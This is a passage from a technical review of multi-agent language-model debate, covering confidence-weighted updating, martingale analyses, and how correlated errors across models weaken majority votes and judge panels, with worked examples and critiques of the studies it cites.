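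Wu and colleagues had every agent rate its confidence from 1 to 10, and let the other agents see the ratings in only one of two conditions. Everything else stayed the same, including a final majority vote with equal weights, so the comparison isolates the effect of reading the numbers. After running 100 puzzles per condition, they concluded that showing confidence offered limited gains. The models' strength and variety mattered much more. However, the ratings were uncalibrated, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning models would benefit from calibrated scores like ConfMAD's.

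Stronger models may also give less weight to other agents' opinions. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) tested how models react to popularity in 13 experiments where they read and recommended songs. Reasoning models and more capable models followed the crowd less, but this did not ensure that a group would correct an early mistake. This evidence is indirect because popularity is a different signal from confidence. If the same holds for confidence, stronger models will be harder to mislead with inflated scores, though accurate scores may also do less to correct their mistakes.

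## Why would confidence help a debate that otherwise gains nothing?

If debating agents only count one another's answers, debate doesn't change their average chance of being right, because right and wrong answers influence them in proportion to how often they occur. Confidence can change this when more confident answers are more often right. Weighting answers by confidence then gives the right ones more influence than their number alone would.

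### A vote did better than a debate

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a small open model answer questions from seven tests. They compared a majority vote on the first answers with several forms of debate. With Qwen2.5-7B, the vote averaged 76.9% and the best form of debate 73.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%.

For Qwen, the whole gap came from the two mathematics tests:

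| Test | One agent | Majority vote | Best debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 99.0% | 76.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.1% | 94.0% | 88.7% |
| Average of the other five | 67.2% | 69.1% | 70.3% |

On the other five tests, which cover medicine, logic, common sense and judgements of helpfulness, debate was 1.3 points ahead of voting. That is too little to mean much with about 1,300 questions. Three copies of GPT-4 also gained nothing from debate, averaging 83.4% on four tests with a vote and 83.3% after one round of debate.

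Du and colleagues found that debate outperformed voting on GSM8K. Choi and colleagues trace part of the difference to the software that extracts each agent's final answer from its text. With the older extraction method, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When they told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, debate rose to 88.7% and voting to 94.0%.

### Why the expected belief stays put

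To explain these results, Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. In each round, it receives every agent's answer, including its own, and adds one to the matching count for each answer.

Let $a$ be the count for the right answer, $S$ the total of all counts, and $p = a/S$ the belief in the right answer. If $k$ of the $N$ answers heard are right, the new belief is

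$$p' = \frac{a+k}{S+N}.$$

The agents are identical and hear the same answers, so each is right with the same probability $p$, and the expected value of $k$ is $Np$. Since $a = pS$,

$$E[p'] = \frac{pS + Np}{S+N} = p.$$

Mathematicians call a sequence a martingale when its expected next value always equals its current one. A single debate of this kind can still move towards the right answer or away from it, but these movements cancel out on average.

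Debate can change the accuracy of a majority vote even when it leaves the agents' average belief unchanged. Agents that hear the same answers drift together, so a bad first round misleads all of them. If three agents each start with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, the majority is right 64.8% of the time before a debate and 64.2% after one round. With the counts reversed, the figures are 35.2% and 35.8%. The model therefore predicts that debate slightly lowers accuracy where agents are usually right and slightly raises it where they are usually wrong. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues found that debate tends to help more on harder tests.

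Choi and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how often a majority vote is right. But with five agents and four options, the bound applies only if the right answer leads the runner-up by at least 89 percentage points, so for small groups the evidence for voting comes from the experiments.

They checked the martingale claim by tracking the agents' average accuracy from round to round, and most of the curves are nearly flat. However, the curves start at round one, and so miss an earlier drop on the two math tests. Qwen's average in round one was 54.0% on arithmetic, compared with 81.4% for an agent working alone, and 77.4% on GSM8K, compared with 87.1%. A neutral process would not lose 27 points at the first step, so something about the debate made each agent worse at mathematics, which the counting model does not explain. On the other five tests, accuracy in round one was within two points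 of what the agents scored alone, but on one of them, formal logic, it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over the five rounds.

### A debate that never loses a right answer

If the average doesn't change because gains and losses cancel, preventing the losses should help. Choi and colleagues tested this by using an answer key to make each agent keep the right answer for the rest of the debate once it had given it. Over five rounds, this raised Qwen's average from 70.8% to 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for voting. A version in which each agent saw only some of the others reached 83.6%.

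Like DebUnc's perfect signal, the answer key gives a rough upper limit on what better debate rules could achieve with the same agents. The limit is only rough because the locked debates scored 92% to 94% on arithmetic, while the vote scored 99%.

The researchers then replaced the answer key with the majority answer from the previous round. One rule had agents that agreed with the majority keep their answers, and another had each agent adopt the majority answer with 30% probability. Both raised the average for a two-round debate from about 73% to 76.3%, just short of the vote. Most of that gain came from arithmetic questions, so the rules mainly undid the harm from debating.

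### What confidence changes

Zhu and colleagues keep the counting model but let each answer add its confidence to the count instead of adding one. If $W_R$ is the total confidence behind right answers in a round and $W_F$ the total behind wrong ones, then

$$p' = \frac{a + W_R}{S + W_R + W_F}.$$

The new belief is a weighted average of the old belief, $p$, and the share of confidence behind right answers, so it tends to rise when that share tends to exceed $p$. The theorem covers identical agents that all receive one another's answers. If their confidence correlates positively with correctness, belief in the right answer is a submartingale, meaning that its expected value never falls from one round to the next and sometimes rises.

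Take three agents that each start with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one. The table gives each agent's belief after one round, for every possible number of right answers:

| Right answers heard | Chance | Equal weights | Right answers weigh 1.5 | Wrong answers weigh 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.316 |
| 1 | 28.8% | 0.500 | 0.529 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 43.2% | 0.625 | 0.667 | 0.588 |
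| 3 | 21.6% | 0.750 | 0.789 | 0.750 |
| Expected belief | | 0.600 | 0.635 | 0.564 |

A majority vote after the round shows the same effect. It is right 68.8% of the time when right answers weigh more and 59.0% when wrong answers do, compared with 64.8% for a vote before the debate. Confidence can therefore make a debate more or less accurate than voting without one, depending on whether it gives more weight to right or wrong answers.

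The example assumes an unrealistically accurate confidence signal, in which every right answer gets the higher weight and no wrong one does. With such a signal, a system could skip the debate, pick an answer with the higher weight, and be right 93.6% of the time. Real signals are much noisier. Even the best one that Taubenfeld and colleagues tested ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 62% of the time. If each right answer has a 60% chance of getting a weight of 1.5, each wrong one has a 40% chance, and answers that don't get it have a weight of 1, the expected belief rises only from 0.600 to 0.607.

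Raw stated confidence would help even less. Using the average confidence scores from *Not All Flips Are Conformity* as weights (99.5 for right answers and 97.2 for wrong ones) gives an expected belief of 0.602. This fits the small or absent gains from showing agents uncalibrated scores. The theorem requires only that confidence discriminate between answers to the same question, not that it be calibrated.

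The proof also has a gap, because Zhu and colleagues replace the average of a ratio with the ratio of two averages, which are generally different. Suppose wrong answers always get a weight of 0.50, while right ones get 1.00 half the time and 0.02 the other half. Right answers have the higher average weight, 0.51, so the theorem's condition holds. But the expected belief in the example falls from 0.600 to 0.597, because a large weight also increases the total it is divided by. The result does hold for agents that answer independently if right answers are at least as likely as wrong ones to exceed any given confidence level. The drop in the counterexample is tiny, so the flaw matters less in practice than whether real agents update their beliefs even roughly as the theorem assumes.

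### Do real agents count answers?

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the model reduces an agent's thinking to counting. It leaves out the order in which an agent reads the answers and any rethinking it does on its own. They also trained two small language models to state and use confidence.

Even when identical agents all hear one another, the martingale result depends on belief moving in proportion to the share of answers heard. Suppose each of the three agents adopted the majority answer instead. Each would then be right 64.8% of the time rather than 60%, without considering any reasons. That only raises each agent's accuracy to that of a majority vote, and if the agents usually started out wrong, it would make them less accurate.

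Some real debates lose far more accuracy than the counting model predicts. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They compared a majority vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell after debate in all ten groups, by an average of 3.4 points. It fell in seven groups on MMLU and in four on GSM8K.

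Each run used only 100 questions, so many of these changes are within the margin of error, but the largest are not. Three copies of Mistral dropped from 33.6% to 24.4% on MMLU, about the score expected from guessing among four options. A group with one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. Wynn and colleagues found that agents often abandoned right answers after reading one another's reasoning, and suggest this happened because the agents tended to agree rather than challenge a bad argument. In terms of the worked example, the extra weight seems to have gone to wrong answers.

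A group of different models could also gain from debate. With one copy of each model, accuracy on MMLU rose from 57.8% with a vote to 63.4% after debate. But GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model, scored 82.6% alone, far better than either.

The quality of the reasons seems to matter too. Wu and colleagues had agents discuss their logic puzzles one character at a time, with a chance to revise after each discussion, so the researchers could follow individual changes of mind. Majority pressure suppressed independent corrections, but effective teams did overturn a wrong consensus, and reasoning that followed valid arguments best predicted improvement. An agent that only counted answers would respond to the majority the same way whatever arguments the majority gave.

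The clearest departure from the martingale comes from mathematics. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured each agent's own accuracy, with no vote at the end. On 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-3B improved from 63.6% to 78.2% over five rounds of debate with the newer Qwen3-4B, which improved from 75.2% to 84.6%. Their average accuracy rose by 12 points. If agents with equal total counts only counted answers, the weaker one could gain from the stronger, but their average would not change. Two copies of Qwen2.5-3B gained only about 3.5 points.

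A plausible explanation is that an agent can check a worked solution more easily than a bare claim about medicine or common sense. But part of the rise may come from extra attempts at each problem. The main results don't include a debate between two copies of Qwen3-4B, which would show how much that model improves without a different partner.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) proposes breaking the symmetry between agents by having a leader control the answer while the others only criticise it. The martingale argument then no longer applies, but the answer improves only if the leader accepts good criticism more often than bad.

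The counting model also requires a fixed list of possible answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative tasks have no such list, so the martingale result doesn't show whether debate improves them. In a test by Choi and colleagues on summaries of 30 news articles, the best agent's word overlap with reference summaries rose only from 0.269 in the first round to 0.283 in the third, compared with 0.276 for the best agent without debate.

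### Weighting agents by how well they predict the others

Confidence fails when most agents are sure of the same wrong answer. *Breaking the Martingale Curse* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different weight for such cases. Each agent privately states its own belief and predicts the average belief of the others. The idea is that an agent that recognizes a common mistake can predict that others will make it, while agents that make the mistake expect everyone to agree with them.

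If agent $i$ predicts a probability $q_i(y)$ for each answer $y$, and the others' actual average is $\bar p_{-i}(y)$, its score and new weight are

$$S_i = 1 - \sum_y \big(q_i(y) - \bar p_{-i}(y)\big)^2, \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i\,e^{\eta S_i},$$

where $\eta$ sets how strongly scores affect influence. The final decision uses the squares of the weights.

Suppose four agents assign 90% probability to a wrong answer and predict that the others do too. A fifth assigns 90% to the right answer but correctly predicts that the others favour the wrong one. The fifth agent's prediction scores 1, while the other four score 0.92 because the dissenter lowers the average they were predicting. If beliefs and predictions stay the same, the majority still wins after three rounds with $\eta = 1$, and the dissenter wins only if $\eta$ is above about 2.9. In practice, the dissenter's advantage could shrink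 after the first round, once the other agents have seen that someone disagrees.

Liu and colleagues tested five copies of GPT-4o-mini on questions that a single agent consistently got wrong, drawn from six tests. Average accuracy was 28.6% with equal weights, 34.0% when the weights depended only on the agents' own confidence, and 43.2% with the full method. So confidence helped somewhat even on these hard questions, and the predictions added more. The paper's reported average of 49.9% is an arithmetic error, since the six scores behind it average 43.3%. The gain over the best ordinary debate is therefore 13.6 points, not 20.3.

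The choice of questions favours the method. Most agents had settings that made them give the model's usual answer, while a minority had instructions and extra randomness to make them think differently. On questions where the usual answer is wrong, only agents that depart from it can be right. But a dissenting agent that is wrong can predict the majority's answer just as well as one that is right, so the same weighting could do harm on ordinary questions, where the majority is more often right. Liu and colleagues did not test this. The results also varied erratically with the number of rounds. On medical exam questions, the much larger Qwen3-235B scored 69.7% after two rounds, 27.1% after three and 42.3% after five.

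On the same kind of hard questions, ordinary debates averaged about 22% accuracy, compared with 14.0% for a majority vote. Liu and colleagues take this as refuting the claim that debate is unnecessary. The counting model also predicts a gain when agents usually start out wrong, but its gain in the three-agent example was only 0.6 points, compared with about 8 points here.

### Disagreement between agents and doubt within them

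Qiao and colleagues offer a way to tell when confidence has something to add. They sample each agent's answers repeatedly to estimate its probability distribution $p_i$, then average the distributions of all $N$ agents to get $\bar p$. The entropy $H$ of that average is the group's total uncertainty, which splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(p_i)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(p_i)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

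The epistemic part measures how much the agents disagree with one another. The aleatoric part is the average uncertainty within each agent, which shows up as different answers when the same agent runs again. (Statisticians usually reserve "aleatoric" for randomness in the data, but here it mostly means randomness in how the models generate text.)

With two agents and two possible answers, X and Y, the split looks like this:

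| First agent's probability for X | Second agent's probability for X | Total | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 40% | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same total uncertainty, but confidence cannot settle either case. In one, both agents are equally confident in different answers, so only their reasons can help. In the other, neither agent favors an answer. Confidence is useful in the third row, where the agents favor different answers and one is much more confident than the other.

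In experiments where pairs of agents debated mathematics problems, epistemic uncertainty fell during every type of debate, whether or not the agents were moving towards the right answer. Aleatoric uncertainty stayed low or fell in successful debates, but usually grew sharply in failed ones. Pairs of different models typically began with more disagreement than pairs of copies, which gave them more to learn from each other. *The Value of Variance* (Tang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) similarly measures uncertainty within agents, between agents and in the whole system's output, to detect debates that are converging on a wrong answer.

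Neither part reveals an error that all the agents share. If X is wrong, both agents in the bottom row of the table are certain of the same wrong answer, and the group's measured uncertainty is zero.

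## What goes wrong when models share the same mistakes?

Models that share mistakes often agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes. A rule that treats their votes as independent overstates the group's confidence and can pick the wrong answer. Large studies from 2025 and 2026 found far more shared mistakes than chance would produce, even between models from different companies.

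### How overlap can reverse a choice

Suppose agent A is 65% sure of one answer to a two-option question, while B and C are each 60% sure of the other. If all three err independently, the log-odds rule favours B and C. Their combined odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, compared with 1.86 to 1 for A, so their answer has a 55% chance of being right. Now suppose C is a lightly modified copy of B that always repeats B's answer. C's vote then adds no evidence, the odds for B's answer are only 1.5 to 1, and A's answer is now the one with a 55% chance of being right.

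Most pairs of models fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard identity for the chance that two models with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ are both wrong:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_1 e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

If the errors of B and C have correlation $\rho$, which is 0 when they err independently, both models are wrong with probability 0.16 + 0.24$\rho$ and both are right with probability 0.36 + 0.24$\rho$. Once $\rho$ exceeds about 0.31, the odds that their shared answer is right drop below A's odds of 1.86, and A's answer is the better choice. This assumes that A's errors are unrelated to theirs. Correlations above 0.31 are common among current models.

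### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measures how often their answers match on the questions both got wrong. It excludes correct answers because two accurate models often agree just by being right.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Matches expected from random wrong answers | Matches found |
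|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60.0% |

The random baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. If one wrong option is especially attractive, even models with nothing in common will tend to choose it, so not all of the excess agreement comes from shared training. The cause makes little difference to a vote, because the wrong votes concentrate on one answer either way.

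When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 points on HELM. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also matched more often. According to the HELM regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies would match on 60% of their shared errors, or 74% if each were one standard deviation more accurate. Models from different companies can even match almost every time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

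Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity using the probability each model gave to every option. If $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are two models' probabilities for option $o$, their observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average of $\sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$ over all questions. The measure then adjusts for $c_{\text{exp}}$, the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

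$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models each put all their probability on one of four options and are each right 70% of the time. If they were independent, they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 52% of questions. If they actually agree on 76%, $\kappa$ is 0.5.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes on both MMLU-Pro and hard reasoning tasks. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. In a separate test, nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A model is therefore a poor independent checker of models similar to it.

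Shared mistakes still appear in newer work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

### When every model is wrong

A rule that picks one of the models' answers cannot be right when all of them are wrong. If this happens on a share $\beta$ of questions, the rule's accuracy is at most $1-\beta$. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured $\beta$ for 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%.

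Pairwise correlations can't determine $\beta$, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Imagine three models that are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. If their errors are fully independent, all three are wrong on 12.5% of questions. But the pairwise figures would be the same if either zero or two models were wrong on every question, which makes $\beta$ zero. They would also be the same if either one or three were wrong, which makes $\beta$ 25%. An engineer therefore has to measure $\beta$ on graded questions. Debate can sometimes beat the accuracy ceiling of $1 - \beta$, as it did for Du and colleagues, because agents may write a new answer.

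### Nine models, about two votes

Another way to express the overlap is to ask how many independent votes a group is worth. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of right votes among $N$ agents with the same accuracy $p$:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\big(1 + (N-1)\rho\big)$$

With independent votes, the factor in brackets would be 1. The $N$ correlated votes are therefore only as steady as

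$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their mean error correlation was 0.391, which makes nine votes worth 2.18. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

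The nine-model vote scored 72.0%, and the best single model scored 71.8%. In a simulation where models with the same error patterns voted independently, the vote scored about 94%. The models agreed unanimously on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456.

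Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But ambiguity does not explain most of the overlap, since the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer.

### Choosing models from different families

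A natural remedy is to mix models from different families, but recent measurements suggest that this helps only a little. The table gives the mean correlation between two models' errors:

| Test | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, pairs of sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true-or-false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

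Two other studies found no clear evidence that models from the same family share more errors. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), the raw error correlation was higher between models from different families than between models from the same family, but the difference was not significant after adjusting for capability and subject. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 105 pairs of small models on rough numerical estimates. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.65 by measures that limit the influence of outliers, and errors were not distinguishably more alike in pairs from the same family.

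Even a clear drop in correlation may barely improve the final answer. Suppose two models each accept 30% of the false claims they see. By the identity above, both accept 16.6% of them if the correlation is 0.36, and 14.5% if it is 0.26. Lowering each model's error rate to 25% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would help more, cutting joint acceptance to 13.0%. Gorbett and colleagues tested the effect of mixing model families on 15 open models, using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activations. Mixing families reduced joint acceptance of false claims from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier but increased it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

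Gorbett and colleagues also propose a partial check that needs no answer key. An engineer asks both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The check misses cases where both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, because correct models would also accept one claim and reject the other.

How models write may predict their shared mistakes better than who made them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed pairs of responses to open-ended prompts with a file-compression program. If two responses shrink much more together than separately, they share structure. After removing the effects of length and character frequency, they used this measure to choose diverse groups of five from 38 models. On ten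 unrelated benchmarks, majority votes by these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. Right answers rose from 71.6 to 72.4. The gain is modest, but finding such groups doesn't require an answer key.

### Combining two agents' confidence after a debate

Agents that debate have even more in common, because each has read the other's reasoning. Elahi and colleagues designed two methods for combining confidence in this situation. Two agents each answer before and after one round of debate, which produces four answers, each with a confidence score. The system adjusts these scores by beta calibration before combining them.

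The first method, confidence-gated fusion, begins by choosing one answer from each agent. Let $\ell$ be the log-odds of a confidence. An agent's second answer replaces its first only if

$$\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}} > \tau,$$

where the system learns the threshold $\tau$ for each agent from questions with known answers. With a threshold of 0.5, an agent whose confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.80 passes the gate, because its log-odds rise by 0.54. A rise from 0.70 to 0.75 adds only 0.25, so the agent's first answer stands. In a variant, when one agent starts out much more confident than the other, only the less confident agent reads the other's reasons.

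The second step fuses the two remaining confidences. If the answers match, the system adds their log-odds. If they differ, it picks the more confident agent's answer and subtracts the smaller log-odds from the larger. With $\sigma$ as the logistic function, which turns log-odds back into a probability, the system's confidence is

$$q_{\text{agree}} = \sigma\big(w(\ell_1 + \ell_2)\big), \qquad q_{\text{differ}} = \sigma\big(w\,|\ell_1 - \ell_2|\big).$$

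Setting the shared discount $w$ to 1 treats the agents as independent. A smaller $w$ allows for evidence that both agents share.

The other method, the weighted-stream vote, keeps all four answers. It gives each of the four sources, such as the first agent after debate, a learned weight $w_{i,s} \ge 0$, and scores each candidate answer $y$ by

$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_{i,s:\,y_{i,s}=y} w_{i,s}\,\ell_{i,s},$$

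where $i$ is the agent and $s$ marks whether the answer came before or after the debate. The highest score wins. The system can learn to distrust a source completely by giving it a weight of zero.

### What the discount repairs

Elahi and colleagues tested the methods on 30 pairs of models, drawn from 14 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used six pairs for each of five benchmarks. Two benchmarks covered the stance a text takes on a topic, and the other three covered yes-or-no questions, college subjects from MMLU, and hate speech. They ran every test twice, once with token-probability confidence and once with stated confidence.

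The fitted discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. For the gated method, the discount lowered expected calibration error from 0.100 to 0.055 with token probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 with stated confidence. The table shows what a discount of 0.65 does to agents with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7:

| | No discount | Discount of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 0.90 | 0.81 |
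| Different answers | 0.63 | 0.59 |

A discount of 0.5 would be right if the second agent only repeated the first. The median fitted discount of 0.65 is closer to that value than to the one for independent agents, though it may also correct for other causes of overconfidence.

With two agents, the shared discount corrects the reported probability but never changes the chosen answer. If the agents agree, there is only one answer to choose. If they differ, multiplying both log-odds by the same positive number keeps the larger one larger. The same is true of A, B and C if all three get the same discount. To choose A's answer instead, a system has to discount B and C's shared evidence separately. Their combined log-odds are 0.81, and multiplying only that total by 0.65 would reduce it to 0.53, below A's 0.62.

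Using the same discount for agreement and disagreement is also questionable, because positive correlation makes agreement less informative but should make disagreement more informative about which agent is right. If the agents in the table are right 80% and 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the stronger agent is right in 69% of the cases where exactly one is right. The discount instead lowers the estimate from 0.63 to 0.59. Disputed questions tend to be harder, which may justify some reduction, but a separate discount for disagreements would be worth testing.

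Gated fusion ranked its answers by reliability better than the stronger agent alone did. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve rose by a median of 6.1 points with token probabilities and 4.7 with stated confidence. The weighted-stream vote had the largest average gains on MMLU. Even with the discount, gated fusion's calibration error was nearly twice the average of about 0.03 for a single calibrated agent after debate.

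The debate seems to have contributed little to the better ranking. Elahi and colleagues conclude that the gate and the fusion step both matter, but in their comparison most of the improvement came from fusion. Fusing the agents' first answers without debate came within a median of 0.08 points of the full method when using token probabilities, and within 0.45 points when using stated confidence.

### The re-tests of ConfMAD and DebUnc

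The same experiments included simplified versions of ConfMAD and DebUnc, the two methods that let debating agents use one another's confidence. Elahi and colleagues worked from stored debates in which the agents had not seen confidence scores, so they could test only how each method picks its final answer. For ConfMAD, they took the more confident agent's answer after the debate. For DebUnc, which ends in a majority vote, they chose an answer at random whenever the two agents disagreed.

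The table shows the change in weighted F1, an accuracy measure that combines the scores for each answer category, compared with the agent that did better alone on the validation questions. All rows that use confidence are based on token probabilities.

| Method | BoolQ (yes or no) | VAST (stance) | EZStance (stance) | HatEval (hate speech) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain debate | −4.8 | −6.0 | −8.2 | −3.3 | +4.4 |
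| ConfMAD's final choice | −5.1 | −6.1 | −7.9 | −3.4 | +4.1 |
| DebUnc's vote with coin flips | −20.3 | −11.7 | −10.9 | −4.0 | +2.4 |
| Weighted-stream vote | +0.7 | +0.7 | −0.6 | +1.8 | +3.6 |
| Gated fusion | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.3 | +1.6 | +1.9 |

The plain-debate row uses the agent that did better after debate on the validation questions. Choosing the more confident agent on each question worked about as well. The low DebUnc scores mostly reflect the coin flips, which a group of three would rarely need. Neither row shows what happens when agents read or attend to confidence during a debate, so the re-tests do not contradict the original results. The new methods avoided most of the losses that debate caused outside MMLU, but only in one-round debates between two agents.

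### Rules that use correlations between models

With three or more agents, a system can learn from how often each pair agrees. *Beyond Majority Voting* uses this to estimate each agent's accuracy without an answer key, then weights the votes by log-odds. On two-option questions, if agents $i$ and $j$ err independently and have accuracies $x_i$ and $x_j$, their agreement rate $g_{ij}$ satisfies

$$2g_{ij} - 1 = (2x_i - 1)(2x_j - 1).$$

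Three agents give three such equations with three unknowns. If the first two agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%, assuming each does better than chance.

Shared mistakes violate the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose the second and third agents have a common weakness that raises their agreement to 80%, while their accuracies stay the same. Solving the equations now gives estimated accuracies of 75%, 97% and 82%, so the best agent looks like the worst, and the two that share mistakes gain weight.

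A second rule in the paper, Inverse Surprising Popularity, adjusts the vote count directly. For each answer $s$ among $K$ options, it computes

$$\text{Adv}(s) = \sum_i \mathbf{1}[a_i = s] - \sum_i \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{a \ne a_j} P(A_i = s \mid A_j = a),$$

where $a_i$ is agent $i$'s answer and the probabilities come from the agents' past answers. The subtracted part is how many votes $s$ would be expected to get if the other agents had answered differently. Take two agents that are always right and two that guess between two options. A plain vote is right 87.5% of the time, because it sometimes ends in a tie. The new rule is always right, because it favours the two agents that always agree. But two copies of a guessing agent would also always agree, and the rule would favour them just as much.

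The researchers tested both rules on GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. The tasks were predicting which of two responses people prefer (UltraFeedback), answering MMLU questions, and predicting which women would drop out of a maternal health phone programme (ARMMAN).

| Task | Majority vote | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Estimated log-odds weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
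| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains were largest on MMLU questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. Estimated weights scored 24.8% there, compared with 17.2% for a majority vote, but still got about three quarters of the questions wrong. The researchers needed the answer key to find these questions. Adding a weaker model from the same family as each original lowered accuracy on all three tasks under every rule, although the new rules still beat a majority vote.

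Kohli's group of models with more heavily correlated errors gained less. An older method that also estimates accuracy from agreement scored 70.7% on the main test, below the majority vote's 72.0%. Weights computed from the measured error correlations helped on one dataset but did worse than a majority vote on another.

Other rules model the dependence itself. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give every pair of judges a term for its tendency to vote alike on yes-or-no questions. If $J_j$ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, the log-odds that the right answer is yes are

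$$b_0 + \sum_j a_j J_j + \sum_{j<k} b_{jk} J_j J_k.$$

The last sum lets a joint yes from two judges count for less than their separate votes would. It disappears if the judges' tendency to vote alike is the same whether the right answer is yes or no. The best rule is then still a weighted vote, but its weights and cut-off must account for the correlations. In reported tests with six models, this approach did better than classical methods at judging relevance, toxicity and summaries.

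*CARE* (2026) looks for hidden factors that influence all the judges' scores and tries to separate them from true quality. *VoirDire* (2026) instead makes controlled changes, records how the judges' scores shift, and reduces the influence of those shifts when it combines later scores.

Accounting for correlated errors may improve a vote less than simpler changes do. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* reports that 82% of the total gain over a majority vote came from choosing a better number of votes to require while assuming that errors were independent. Accounting for the correlations added the other 18%.

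## When should a system hold a debate, and when should it give no answer?

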